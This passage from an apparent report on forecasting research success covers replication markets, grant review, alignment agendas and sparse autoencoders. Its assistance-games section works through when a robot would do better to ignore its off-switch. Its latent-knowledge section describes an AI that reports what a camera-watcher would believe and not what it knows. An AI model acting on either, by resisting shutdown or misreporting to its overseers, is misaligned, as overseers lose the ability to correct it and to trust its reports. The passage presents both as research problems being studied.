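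These results are true in a way that candidate-gene results were not, but they are not yet very useful for treating patients. In the 2025 study, a score that adds up the effects of many variants explained at most 5.8% of the variation in depression risk. It did best for people of European ancestry, who make up most of the samples. The heritability estimate from twins is 37%, and researchers still disagree about how much of the gap is due to undiscovered variants and how much to flaws in the twin method.

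Researchers also dispute what a GWAS measures. A variant may be common in a region where people are poorer for reasons unrelated to genes. Parents pass on genes and also provide a home, which their own genes influence. People also tend to have children with partners who resemble them. Each of these can link a variant to a trait even if the variant has no direct effect on the person who carries it.

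Comparing siblings removes most of this confounding, because each child inherits one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random. Laurence Howe and colleagues (2022) did this with 178,086 siblings. The estimated effects on educational attainment shrank by roughly half. Those on depressive symptoms and cognitive ability also shrank, while those on cholesterol and most other molecular traits hardly changed. So the first GWAS estimates for behaviour were often too large, but the associations did not disappear the way the candidate-gene associations had.

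Gene-by-environment interactions have also lasted as a research question. Twin studies suggest, for example, that genes matter more for teenagers' substance use when parents supervise them less. *Gene-environment interactions*, a geneticist's essay in The Infinitesimal, explains why single genes rarely show such effects. Environmental factors that act close to one gene can change that gene's effect in particular, but broad influences, probably including stress, tend to strengthen or weaken many genes' effects at once.

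### When the warnings came, and who heeded them

Criticism began before the boom. Border and colleagues trace it to a 1994 review in *Science* by geneticists Eric Lander and Nicholas Schork. *The Lancet* published a paper on false reports of genetic associations in 2003, the same year as Caspi's study. UCSF's *Depression Gene Risk Doubted* (2009) reports that Neil Risch, whose meta-analysis had just found no association, said GWAS gave more reliable results.

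Several critics worked in behavioural genetics themselves. John Hewitt, the editor of the journal *Behavior Genetics*, set stricter conditions for candidate-gene papers in September 2011, though authors could still submit to other journals. Hewitt (2012) called the literature "full of reports that have not stood up to rigorous replication" in *Editorial Policy on Candidate Gene Association and Candidate Gene-by-Environment Interaction Studies*.

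The sociologist Aaron Panofsky's book *Misbehaving Science* (2014) helps explain why a rule in one journal had limited effect. He describes behavioural genetics as an archipelago of loosely connected groups of psychologists, psychiatrists, animal researchers and geneticists. After bitter arguments about race and intelligence from 1969 onwards, the field never developed the authority to enforce common standards, and its members could gain attention with provocative claims that colleagues did little to restrain. Panofsky relied on interviews and historical documents, and he did not compare fields with different structures to see which corrected errors faster. Still, his account fits that of Dick and colleagues, who report that much of the growth in candidate-gene interaction research came from social scientists outside behavioural genetics, while the geneticists were moving on to GWAS.

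Border and colleagues found no decline in the popularity of depression candidate genes over a period ending 22 years after the 1994 review. They agreed with an advisory group to the US National Institute of Mental Health that researchers should abandon the old hypotheses. In CU Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019), Border called efforts to find one or a handful of genes that determine depression "doomed to fail".

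Some researchers changed course. *Investigating the role of the relaxin-3/RXFP3 system in neuropsychiatric disorders* tested a candidate system, found little, and cited Border's study as a reason to move away from the method. Others continued to study candidate genes. In July 2020, Zhao, Chen and colleagues reported on three candidate genes and two environmental factors in *Association Between FoxO1, A2M, and TGF-β1, Environmental Factors, and Major Depressive Disorder*. Jiang, Chen and Chen (2023) reviewed 44 studies published up to March 2022 in *Candidate gene-environment interactions in substance abuse*, and 38 of them had reported at least one interaction. That 86% rate is about what Duncan and Keller's findings suggest for a literature made up mostly of first reports. *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder*, which looked at patients in north-western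 Pakistan, found no link but recommended studying the same six genes in more detail.

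## How well experts foresee which results will hold

The geneticists who warned against candidate genes were right, but a funder who consulted several specialists in 2005 could have received conflicting advice. Funders mostly rely on such advice, so it matters how often experts are right. Researchers have measured this best for a narrow question, whether a published result will replicate.

### Betting on replications

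Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015), in *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, let psychologists bet on whether 44 findings from three leading psychology journals would replicate. Other teams were about to test these findings again, and a replication counted as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Each trader had $100 to spend on contracts that paid $1 if a replication succeeded, so a price of 70 cents was roughly a collective forecast of a 70% chance of success. Just under fifty people traded in each of two rounds, in 2012 and 2014, and nobody could bet on a replication they were helping to run.

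The teams finished 41 replications in time, and 16 succeeded. If a price above 50 cents counts as a forecast of success, market prices correctly predicted 29 of the 41 results (71%). Always predicting failure would have been right 25 times (61%), but few people would have chosen that rule beforehand; the average price was 55 cents. Trusting every published finding would have been right 39% of the time. In a survey before trading, the same people gave their own probabilities, and the average answer was right for 23 of 40 findings. Giving more weight to people who rated themselves as more expert lowered that to 20.

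Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments with samples about five times as large as the originals on average. Thirteen replicated, and the market predicted 18 of the 21 outcomes correctly. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting replicability*, pooled these two projects with two others. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, later added classic findings on social psychology and decision making. The "constant guess" below is the score from always predicting the outcome that turned out to be more common in that project.

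| Findings | Number | Replicated | Constant guess | Survey | Market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, three journals | 40 | 38% | 63% | 58% | 70% |
| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories | 24 | 46% | 54% | 67% | 75% |
| *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| Classic findings | 28 | 57% | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| All | 131 | 50% | 60% | 66% | 71% |

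Experts clearly have some ability to predict which findings will replicate, but they do only modestly better than the constant guess, and in economics they did no better. They were also too optimistic. In the four pooled projects, the average market price implied a 63% chance of replication, but 49% of the findings replicated.

A much simpler method, based on the original study's p-value, predicts replication about as accurately as a prediction market. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. In the four pooled projects, 74% of findings with an original p-value below 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of the others. Predicting that only the first group would replicate would therefore have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the market. The comparison slightly favours this rule, because researchers proposed the 0.005 threshold after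 some of these replications had finished. Market prices also correlated more strongly with the outcomes (0.58, against 0.46 for the rule) because they distinguish more than two levels of confidence. But traders could read the original papers, so the prices probably partly reflected the p-values.

Dreber and colleagues also used the market prices and the studies' statistical power to estimate how likely each hypothesis was to be true at each stage of testing. The median hypothesis had a 9% chance before anyone tested it and 56% after the first positive result. A successful replication raised the median to 98%, and a failed one lowered it to 6%. No forecast in this literature changes the odds that much, so experts are more useful for choosing which results to replicate than as a substitute for replication.

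In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 online experiments would replicate. The traders knew that the 12 experiments with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest and two chosen at random would be repeated. Ten of the top 12 replicated, but so did four of the bottom 12, which a funder would have missed by dismissing that group untested.

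### The SCORE programme

The largest test so far is SCORE, a DARPA-funded project that published its main results in April 2026. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports that 55% of 274 claims from 164 papers replicated. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that the rate was 49% when counted by paper, and that the effects were less than half as large as in the original studies.

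Two teams forecast the replicability of 3,000 papers. One ran surveys and prediction markets, while the other had small groups estimate, discuss and then estimate again. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) compared the forecasts with 37 replications. The markets were right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%. If those 37 papers were typical of the SCORE project, giving the same answer for every paper would have been right about half the time.

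Both methods also had an AUC of 0.76. The AUC is the chance that a finding that replicated had a higher forecast than one that did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. With only 37 outcomes, luck could easily move the accuracy figures by ten points in either direction. The programme announced figures of 76% and 78% for the two methods, using for each the measure on which it scored highest.

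It is less clear who counts as an expert. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science* (2025) compared how well beginners and more experienced participants predicted whether claims from COVID-19 preprints would replicate. Both groups did somewhat better than chance, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Knowing how to read a study may matter more than years in the field, although a single comparison can't establish that.

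The replication results used to score forecasts are uncertain. López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, examined the methods SCORE used to judge success and found that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a definite conclusion. Some forecasts scored as wrong may therefore have been right about whether the effect exists, and some scored as right may have been wrong.

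### Grant review

Grant reviewers have a harder task, because the research has not happened yet. The NIH gives each application a percentile score, the percentage of applications that reviewers rated at least as highly, so low scores are good. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) re-examined an analysis of more than 130,000 grants awarded from 1980 to 2008. That analysis had found that a score one standard deviation worse went with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer papers, even after adjusting for the applicant's record and institution. Reviewers therefore seemed to notice something in the proposals that a list of publications would not have shown.

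Fang and colleagues kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, since the NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Among these grants, the score explained about 1% of the variation in productivity. Its AUC for identifying grants with above-average citations was 0.54, and 17% of the grants with a perfect score of zero produced no citations.

These findings are compatible. The average grant in the original data received 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A drop of 15% is about 44 citations, or 0.08 standard deviations, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.08 and explains 0.6% of the variation. Better scores go with more citations on average over thousands of grants, but they are nearly useless to a funder comparing two good proposals.

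Neither analysis fully tests reviewers, because both include only funded projects. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, by Lindner and Nakamura (2015), illustrates this problem using a pilot selection test. The correlation between test scores and completing training was 0.64 among all applicants, but only 0.18 among the 13% with the best scores. It fell because the weak candidates, who were easiest to identify, were no longer in the data.

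It is also hard to test how well review scores predict the results of grants, because few applications with poor scores get funded. Of the 39,337 applications that Lindner and Nakamura studied, NIH funded 17%, and 97% of those had scores in the best 30%. The exceptions were not a random sample, because NIH staff picked the ones they thought most promising. Staff also negotiated changes to budgets and designs after the review, so reviewers had scored a different version of the project from the one NIH funded. A fair test would fund some applications at random across the whole range of scores, which few agencies would want to do.

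Rejected conference papers offer a partial way around this, because their authors often publish them elsewhere. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, studied 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Wang compared rules for choosing which of these papers to accept if the conference had taken 10% more. Choosing the papers with the highest average scores did better than a lottery, as measured by later citations, so reviewers' scores help predict citations even among rejected papers.

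Some funders have tried or proposed a "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. To imitate this, Wang ranked papers by how far the most enthusiastic reviewer stood apart from the others. This rule did about as well as a lottery, and the papers it chose were 7.75 percentile points lower in citations than those picked by average score (95% interval 4.35 to 11.09). This is evidence against assuming that a lone enthusiast has seen what others missed. But reviewers with a real ticket would use it more carefully than a formula does, and these reviewers were judging finished papers, not proposals. Wang could also verify citations for only 70% of the rejected papers.

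Chance strongly influences close funding decisions. Wang cites an Australian analysis of 620 funded grants, which found that 59% would sometimes have lost their funding if the panel had drawn different reviewers. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers identify the best 20% of applications and then choose among them by lottery or according to the agency's priorities. New Zealand's Health Research Council already uses a lottery for one of its schemes. Wang also cites a review of 105 studies, which found that the clearest documented effect of grant review was a bias against innovative work.

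### Machine forecasts

Software could make such forecasts for thousands of papers at little cost. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three systems that SCORE funded. The systems imitated the pattern of experts' ratings fairly well but failed to separate claims that replicated from those that did not.

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a public competition that began in 2025, accepted any automated method, including language models. Teams received the results of earlier replications for training and then gave each new claim a probability of replicating. The competition used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails. Answering 0.5 every time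 scores 0.25, so a useful method has to score lower. Andrew Tyner reported the last of three rounds in August 2026:

| Round | Claims | Teams | Teams that beat 0.25 | Replicated, most trusted fifth of claims | Replicated, least trusted fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 10 | 0 | 4 points above the least trusted | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 | 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 15 | 8 | 61% | 29% |

In the later rounds, the methods showed real skill at ranking claims by how likely they were to replicate. Their probability estimates were less reliable, and in the third round the claims they rated most likely to replicate did so much less often than forecast. The table also slightly overstates the teams' performance because it shows only the best of each team's entries. A funder could use these tools to sort a long list, but a 90% forecast can't be taken as a 90% chance of replication.

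Language models can also predict what an experiment will find before anyone repeats it, but the results may have been in their training data. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. Its predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.85 overall and at 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in its training data, so training on the results does not explain its accuracy.

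Also in 2024, Xiaoliang Luo and colleagues gave models and neuroscientists two versions of an abstract, one with altered results, and asked which was real. The models were right about 81% of the time and the neuroscientists about 63%. The researchers looked for signs that the models had memorised the abstracts and found none. Choosing between two written results is easier than predicting a result with no options given.

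### From single results to whole agendas

A funder choosing among alignment agendas lacks the clear event, the date within a year or so, and the printed p-value that someone forecasting a replication has. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published a survey in which 53 specialists rated 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability. These ratings show what specialists currently favour, but nobody can score them later because importance and tractability aren't specific outcomes. A question that could be scored is whether three groups with no ties to a method's inventors will use it in published work in 2031.

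Even well-designed questions would take a long time to show who forecasts well, because there are so few agendas. Suppose a survey covers 20 agendas, of which five turn out to last. Someone who predicts that every agenda will fade is right 75% of the time. A panel that gets 17 right scores 85%, but a forecaster whose true accuracy is 75% would get at least 17 right by chance about 23% of the time. Replication forecasters have had more than a hundred outcomes to learn from, and alignment research may not produce that many in a generation.

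Specialists can agree and still be wrong about which results will hold. In the projects that Gordon and colleagues pooled, survey answers and prediction market prices had a correlation of 0.85, yet both overestimated how many findings would replicate. Alignment specialists also usually work on one of the agendas they are rating. Dreber and colleagues could bar people from trading in markets on their own replications, but a similar rule in alignment would exclude many of the people who know an agenda best.

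Experts have a mixed record of forecasting whole research directions. Minsky and Papert were wrong about deeper neural networks, Ron Ohlander was half right about expert systems, and early critics of candidate-gene studies were right. These are a few remembered cases, so we can't estimate an accuracy rate from them.

Experts can be more useful if funders ask them about an agenda's individual results. A funder could list the five findings an agenda most depends on, ask outsiders to estimate the chance that each will replicate, and pay for replications of the doubtful ones. Within months, this would test whether the agenda's claims are true, but not whether its methods will be useful to anyone else or make AI systems safer.

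## How alignment agendas have fared

Since 2023, a small team has published a yearly list of active agendas in technical AI safety. The third edition, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, covers the year to 30 November 2025 and sorts about 800 papers and posts into about 70 agendas. The team spent only about two hours on each entry, but asked 50 researchers to check the parts they knew best.

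The table follows eight of the best-known agendas, so it leaves out agendas that failed unnoticed. The years of most attention are rough judgements based on when the best-known work appeared. "Outputs" are the papers and posts that Arb Research listed for the year to November 2025.

| Agenda | First statement | Most attention | Year to November 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 2014 | 2014–2018 | 10 outputs | Its founding institute dropped it; others continue |
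| Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning | 2016 | 2016–2019 | 5 outputs | Renamed assistance games |
| Impact measures | about 2016 | 2018–2020 | No entry | Dropped as a separate agenda |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | 2017 | 2022 onwards | More than 500 people | Absorbed into product development |
| Debate | 2018 | No clear peak | 6 outputs | Continues |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 2020 | Still large in 2025 | 33 outputs, 100–200 people | Continues, partly with narrower aims |
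| Eliciting latent knowledge | 2021 | 2022 | 5 outputs on theory, 9 on experiments | Split, and the theory renamed |
| Shard theory | 2022 | 2022–2023 | No entry | Name dropped, some methods kept |

### Human feedback and debate

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people prefer. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts their choices:

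chance that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train one model to score another model's outputs, using people's choices between pairs of outputs. If output A scores one point higher than output B, people should choose A 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the model being scored to earn higher scores. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Five years later OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

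Christiano and others saw RLHF as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people can't judge without help. RLHF has since become routine. Arb Research groups its successors under "iterative alignment", which it calls leaderless, and estimates that more than 500 people work on it, mostly at AI companies.

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed debate as one possible next step, with two AI systems arguing opposite sides before a human judge. Suppose one system gives a false total for a column of a million numbers. The judge can't check the sum, but the other system can ask it for the subtotals of the two halves, at least one of which must be wrong. The other system picks a wrong subtotal and repeats the question for that half. After twenty rounds a single number is left, which the judge can check.

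Not every argument can be divided this easily. A dishonest system may build a long argument with a flaw that even its honest opponent can't find. In 2025 Irving and Jonah Brown-Cohen published new rules, called prover–estimator debate, to address this problem. Researchers at AISI and Google DeepMind are continuing the work.

### Assistance games and impact measures

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, a person and a machine play a game with a shared goal. Only the person knows the goal, so the machine has to infer it from what the person does.

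A robot that is unsure whether an action is good for its owner can have a reason to leave its off-switch alone. Suppose it thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average, while letting the owner veto the action if it is bad is worth 6. But if the owner makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth only 6 − 10*e*, so the robot does better to ignore the switch if the owner is wrong more than 40% of the time.

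Researchers now call these problems assistance games. The agenda is small but still active. One of its five outputs in 2025, *AssistanceZero*, was about solving such games at a larger scale.

Impact measures are meant for agents that do damage on the way to a goal. Alex Turner and colleagues proposed a version called attainable utility preservation, in which the agent maximises

reward − *λ* × average change in its ability to achieve other goals.

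Suppose a robot earns 10 points for crossing a room, and the short route breaks a vase, which changes that average by 8. With *λ* = 1, the short route scores 10 − 8 = 2. A detour that loses 1 point for taking longer and changes the average by 1 scores 10 − 1 − 1 = 8, so the robot goes around the vase.

Neither the 2025 edition nor the one before it, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, has a heading for impact measures, and neither explains why. The most likely reason is that the theory was about agents that learn by trial and error, and researchers had turned to language models. The 2024 edition tentatively suggests that such theory is becoming relevant again, because companies use more reinforcement learning to train reasoning models than they did to train earlier chatbots. If so, impact measures could come back as neural networks did, though there is no evidence in the record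 that they have.

### Shard theory and latent knowledge

Turner's next agenda was shard theory, which he and Quintin Pope set out in 2022. They suggested that training gives an agent many partial influences on its behaviour, or shards, each active in certain situations, and that a developer should try to strengthen the shards that favour people. By the end of 2024 the yearly review listed "(Descendents of) shard theory" and described it as more of an empirical machine-learning agenda, and the 2025 review no longer included the entry.

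Shard theory has partly lasted through its methods, although a search for its name would suggest that it had collapsed. Turner's group helped to develop activation engineering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. Arb Research lists 15 outputs on it for 2025. Another product of this research was gradient routing, which confines what a model learns about a subject to a chosen part of the network, where developers can remove it. It now appears under research on making models forget dangerous knowledge.

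The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, posed the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in December 2021. In its example, an AI guards a diamond, and a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI may have worked out that the diamond is gone, and the problem is to train it to say so. Its trainers can only reward answers they can check. An AI that reports what it knows and one that reports what a person watching the camera would believe give different answers only in cases the trainers can't check, so both get the same reward.

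ARC did not find a general solution and changed its approach. It now looks for mathematical "heuristic explanations" of why a network behaves as it does, which could be used to detect when the network produces a normal-looking answer for an abnormal reason. Arb Research estimates that one to ten people work on this. The agenda's five outputs for 2025 include *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* by David Matolcsi, whom the 2024 edition listed among the people working on it. Other researchers kept the original aim and turned to experiments, trying to read a model's knowledge from its internal activity.

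### Agent foundations and interpretability

Agent foundations began as the programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. In 2014 MIRI proposed to define notions such as agency and rational choice precisely enough to reason about systems that rewrite themselves. In early 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication first, since it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time. The 2024 edition listed "MIRI Agent Foundations" among inactive agendas and noted that some of the researchers were continuing elsewhere. Arb Research lists ten outputs from this continuing work for 2025, plus four more on self-modifying agents.

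Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms a network has learned, is the largest of the eight after RLHF. Chris Olah and colleagues set out the programme in 2020. Some of its researchers have since narrowed their aims. The review's 2024 heading was "Good-enough mech interp", and by 2025 *Pragmatic interpretability* had its own entry, covering work that uses simple tools on concrete safety problems instead of reverse-engineering a whole network. Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved in this direction, partly because sparse autoencoders had given it disappointing results on practical tasks.

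None of the eight agendas ended the way candidate gene research did, with a large test that contradicted the main claim. This is only weak evidence in their favor, because few of them made a claim that one test could contradict. They mostly faded or changed when researchers got stuck, moved to a different employer or found another topic more promising.

### Wentworth's selection argument

John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations and related theory, thinks this process favours the wrong work. At the end of 2024 he illustrated this with two invented newcomers. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge, comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves for AI governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, gets some toy results, feels that he is making progress and stays.

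If this happens often enough, it changes the field even if nobody changes their mind about what matters. As an invented example, suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on tractable ones, and each year 60% of the first group and 10% of the second leave. After three years, about 3 people remain on the hard problems and 36 on the tractable ones. A funder who surveyed them would find 92% working on tractable problems and might mistake this for expert judgement. Newcomers would also find more mentors and unfinished projects on the tractable problems. Wentworth adds that the work that spreads best is worse than average, so the problem goes beyond the usual share of poor papers.

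Other researchers disputed the example. They said nobody has proved that eliciting latent knowledge or debate is impossible, and that a researcher who stops at the first theoretical objection may be giving up too early. On this view, Alice was wrong and Bob was right to continue.

A second reply drew on the history of language models. Many academics disliked GPT-2 in 2019, and the 2020 paper on how models improve with size went almost unnoticed at first. Specialists thought such models were only getting better at surface imitation and that real understanding would need a deeper idea. The incremental work that had looked like a distraction turned out to produce most of the progress. Critics also pointed out that without experiments, theorists have no way to find out they have gone wrong.

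Wentworth accepts that most work in any field is poor and that progress can be indirect. He judges a result by whether it is general enough to stay relevant once the rest of the alignment problem is solved, and he thinks most work on training current models fails this test. He makes an exception for interpretability, which he thought could plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as much time as he expected.

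The remaining reply is that a field pursuing many projects at once can progress without every researcher being on the right track. If 100 independent projects each have a 2% chance of mattering, there is an 87% chance that at least one does. Researchers who share half-finished ideas can also catch one another's mistakes sooner than a lone theorist would catch their own. But the calculation holds only if the projects are independent. If all 100 depend on future systems resembling current ones, they could all fail together, and selection of the kind Wentworth describes makes shared assumptions more likely.

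The table fits his account, since agent foundations and the theory of latent knowledge are small while RLHF and interpretability are large. But it would look the same if people had left the theoretical agendas because their questions were badly posed. Checking whether results from the tractable agendas still hold for later generations of models could help distinguish the two explanations, but few people have done this systematically.

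### The pragmatism critique

Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018 and OpenAI in 2021, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that alignment researchers helped all three leading AI companies advance, and that the term "alignment research" has lost most of its meaning as a result.

His evidence is a series of projects. At OpenAI, a team that included safety-minded researchers built WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because they thought looking things up would make it more honest. According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with RLHF. Irving moved to DeepMind and in 2020 helped start its first large language model, Gopher. He then led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, later said of the raw models, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant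 as a way to study alignment directly.

Ngo says the researchers justified RLHF as preparation for better oversight methods, but that these mostly never arrived. But he says work on debate has produced substantive theoretical results, though he has not evaluated them closely.

Christiano defends his work on RLHF by arguing that training on good example conversations would have produced much the same chatbot, so RLHF mattered little to ChatGPT's success. He also thinks that holding RLHF back would have hidden what the models could do and made later progress more abrupt. Ngo answers the first point with an OpenAI test in which raters preferred an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to a model with 175 billion that, by his description, had been trained on good examples. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, objects that the smaller model had probably learned the tastes of that group of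 raters. On the second point, Ngo replies that progress usually compounds, so early work tends to speed up later work.

RLHF was clearly useful to companies, but it is much less clear how much it accelerated AI, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. Ngo himself is not confident that the acceleration was bad for the world. His narrower point, that the line between alignment and capabilities work has blurred, fits the *Safetywashing* results on preference benchmarks.

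If Ngo is right, an agenda's survival is weak evidence of its value for safety. RLHF lasted better than any of the other seven agendas and has the most obvious commercial use. But mechanistic interpretability also grew large, though it is much less useful to product teams, so profit can't be the whole explanation.

The critique is also relevant to which work gets published. In a comment on the essay, Jan Kulveit recalls that in early 2023 his Alignment of Complex Systems group discussed how language models would benefit from space to think and from better software around them. The group saw these as easy ways to make models more capable, so it published nothing about them and continued with theory. It then had trouble keeping staff and getting funding. Researchers who hold back for safety reasons get almost no credit because their restraint isn't visible to others.

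### People and money

Arb Research estimates that the field grows by about 20% a year, which would double it in just under four years. It also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of five large AI companies, and less than 1% at one of them. Many agendas outside the companies are tiny. The learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of agents, has about three people working on it, and several others have between one and ten.

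Funding has grown much faster than the number of people. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, is on course to increase its commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding about sixfold from 2024 to 2026. If the number of people grew 20% a year, it would rise only 44% over those two years, so the funder's money per person may have roughly quadrupled. Both growth figures are rough, and some of the money pays for things other than research.

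How the money divides among agendas is harder to establish. The 2024 edition collected publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024:

| Recipient or agenda | Announced funding, 2023–2024 |
|---|---|
| FAR AI, a research nonprofit | $10.3 million |
| Center for AI Safety | $9.8 million |
| ARC's theory work | $1.7 million |
| Descendants of shard theory | More than $0.58 million |
| Dovetail, a group working on agent foundations | $0.06 million |

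Many entries had no funding figure, and company budgets are private. The 2025 edition stopped compiling funding data, so outsiders can't compare what different agendas cost.

### Why citation tools fit badly

Alignment agendas are too small for the usual forecasts. Arb Research counted outputs under 74 headings in 2025. The median was between eight and nine, and only six headings reached 20. The four-part growth score missed its target once its designers included communities with fewer than 20 papers a year. A few productive months from two doctoral students can double the output of an agenda with eight papers.

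Many of those outputs are forum posts, which citation databases leave out, and companies keep some of their work private. Arb Research built its list by searching preprints for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "steerability", reading every post on the Alignment Forum, and following links on Twitter, according to its *Methodology* page. A search for "alignment" alone also returned unrelated papers on matching sequences. The team then tried using software to group them all into agendas, but the results were poor, so it sorted the papers by hand.

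Even careful counts are hard to compare across years. The list grew from about 200 links in 2023 to 800 in 2025. If the field had grown 20% a year, 200 links would have become only 288, so most of the increase probably came from a more thorough search. The top-level categories also changed, from "control" and "understanding" to "black-box" and "white-box", which makes it hard to trace an agenda from year to year by its heading.

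An agenda also doesn't necessarily end when its team does. OpenAI's Superalignment team, which aimed to build an automated alignment researcher, dissolved in 2024. The 2024 edition listed the team's name as inactive, but one of the compilers argued in the comments that the agenda was continuing on another OpenAI team and elsewhere. A forecaster would have to decide whether to count this as a collapse.

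The diffusion index has a different problem. It treats citations from socially distant teams as a good sign, but a few companies, institutes and funders employ or support most alignment researchers. Arb Research could cover much of the field by collecting every paper by about 120 researchers. Nearly every agenda, including the good ones, would look narrow on a map of co-authors, so an analyst would have to compare alignment agendas only with one another.

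There is also little time to judge an agenda. Shard theory went from its first statement to having no entry of its own in about three years, the full span of one growth forecast. The models researchers study change even faster. A finding about a 2023 chatbot may be cited for years without anyone checking whether it holds for current commercial systems. A method that fails on the newest model may still have been sound for the model it was developed for.

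## Sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are easier to test than most alignment agendas because researchers have released trained SAEs that anyone can compare with simpler tools. Between 2023 and 2024, SAEs went from a few experiments on small models to one of the most popular topics in mechanistic interpretability. In 2025, one of the main teams developing them publicly cut back its work on them.

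### How a sparse autoencoder works

When a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each word or part of a word. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, each list has 2,304 numbers. A single number is usually hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

The superposition hypothesis offers an explanation. It holds that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across all the activations, and that only a few concepts are present at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write it as

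*x* = *a*₁*f*₁ + *a*₂*f*₂ + … + *a*ₘ*f*ₘ,

where *x* is the list of activations, the *f*s are the directions and nearly all of the amounts *a* are zero.

An SAE tries to recover these directions from the activations alone, without labelled examples. An encoder turns *x* into a longer list *z* of feature strengths, none of them negative. A decoder then rebuilds *x* by adding up one direction *d* per feature, each multiplied by its strength:

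*x̂* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ + a constant.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to minimise the average, over many millions of activations, of

loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The rest is the sparsity penalty, and *λ* sets its weight.

Suppose a model has two neurons with activations (3, 4), and the SAE has features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activations exactly with strengths of 3 and 4 on the first two features, or with a strength of 5 on the third. The penalty is 7*λ* in the first case and 5*λ* in the second, so training favours the single feature. The penalty also makes features slightly too weak. With *λ* = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the single feature has a strength of 4.95 instead of 5. Later designs limit the number of active features in other ways. For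 example, TopK keeps only the *k* strongest features, and JumpReLU switches off any feature below a learned threshold.

To find out what a feature represents, researchers collect the texts that activate it most and ask a language model to describe what those texts have in common. A language model then uses that description to predict which other texts activate the feature, and the accuracy of its predictions is the feature's auto-interpretability score.

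Sparse autoencoders are trained only to rebuild a model's activations from a few features. Researchers had to assume that the features that do this best are the model's own concepts. If they were, a safety team might be able to list them all and check whether any that involve deception were active.

### The rise

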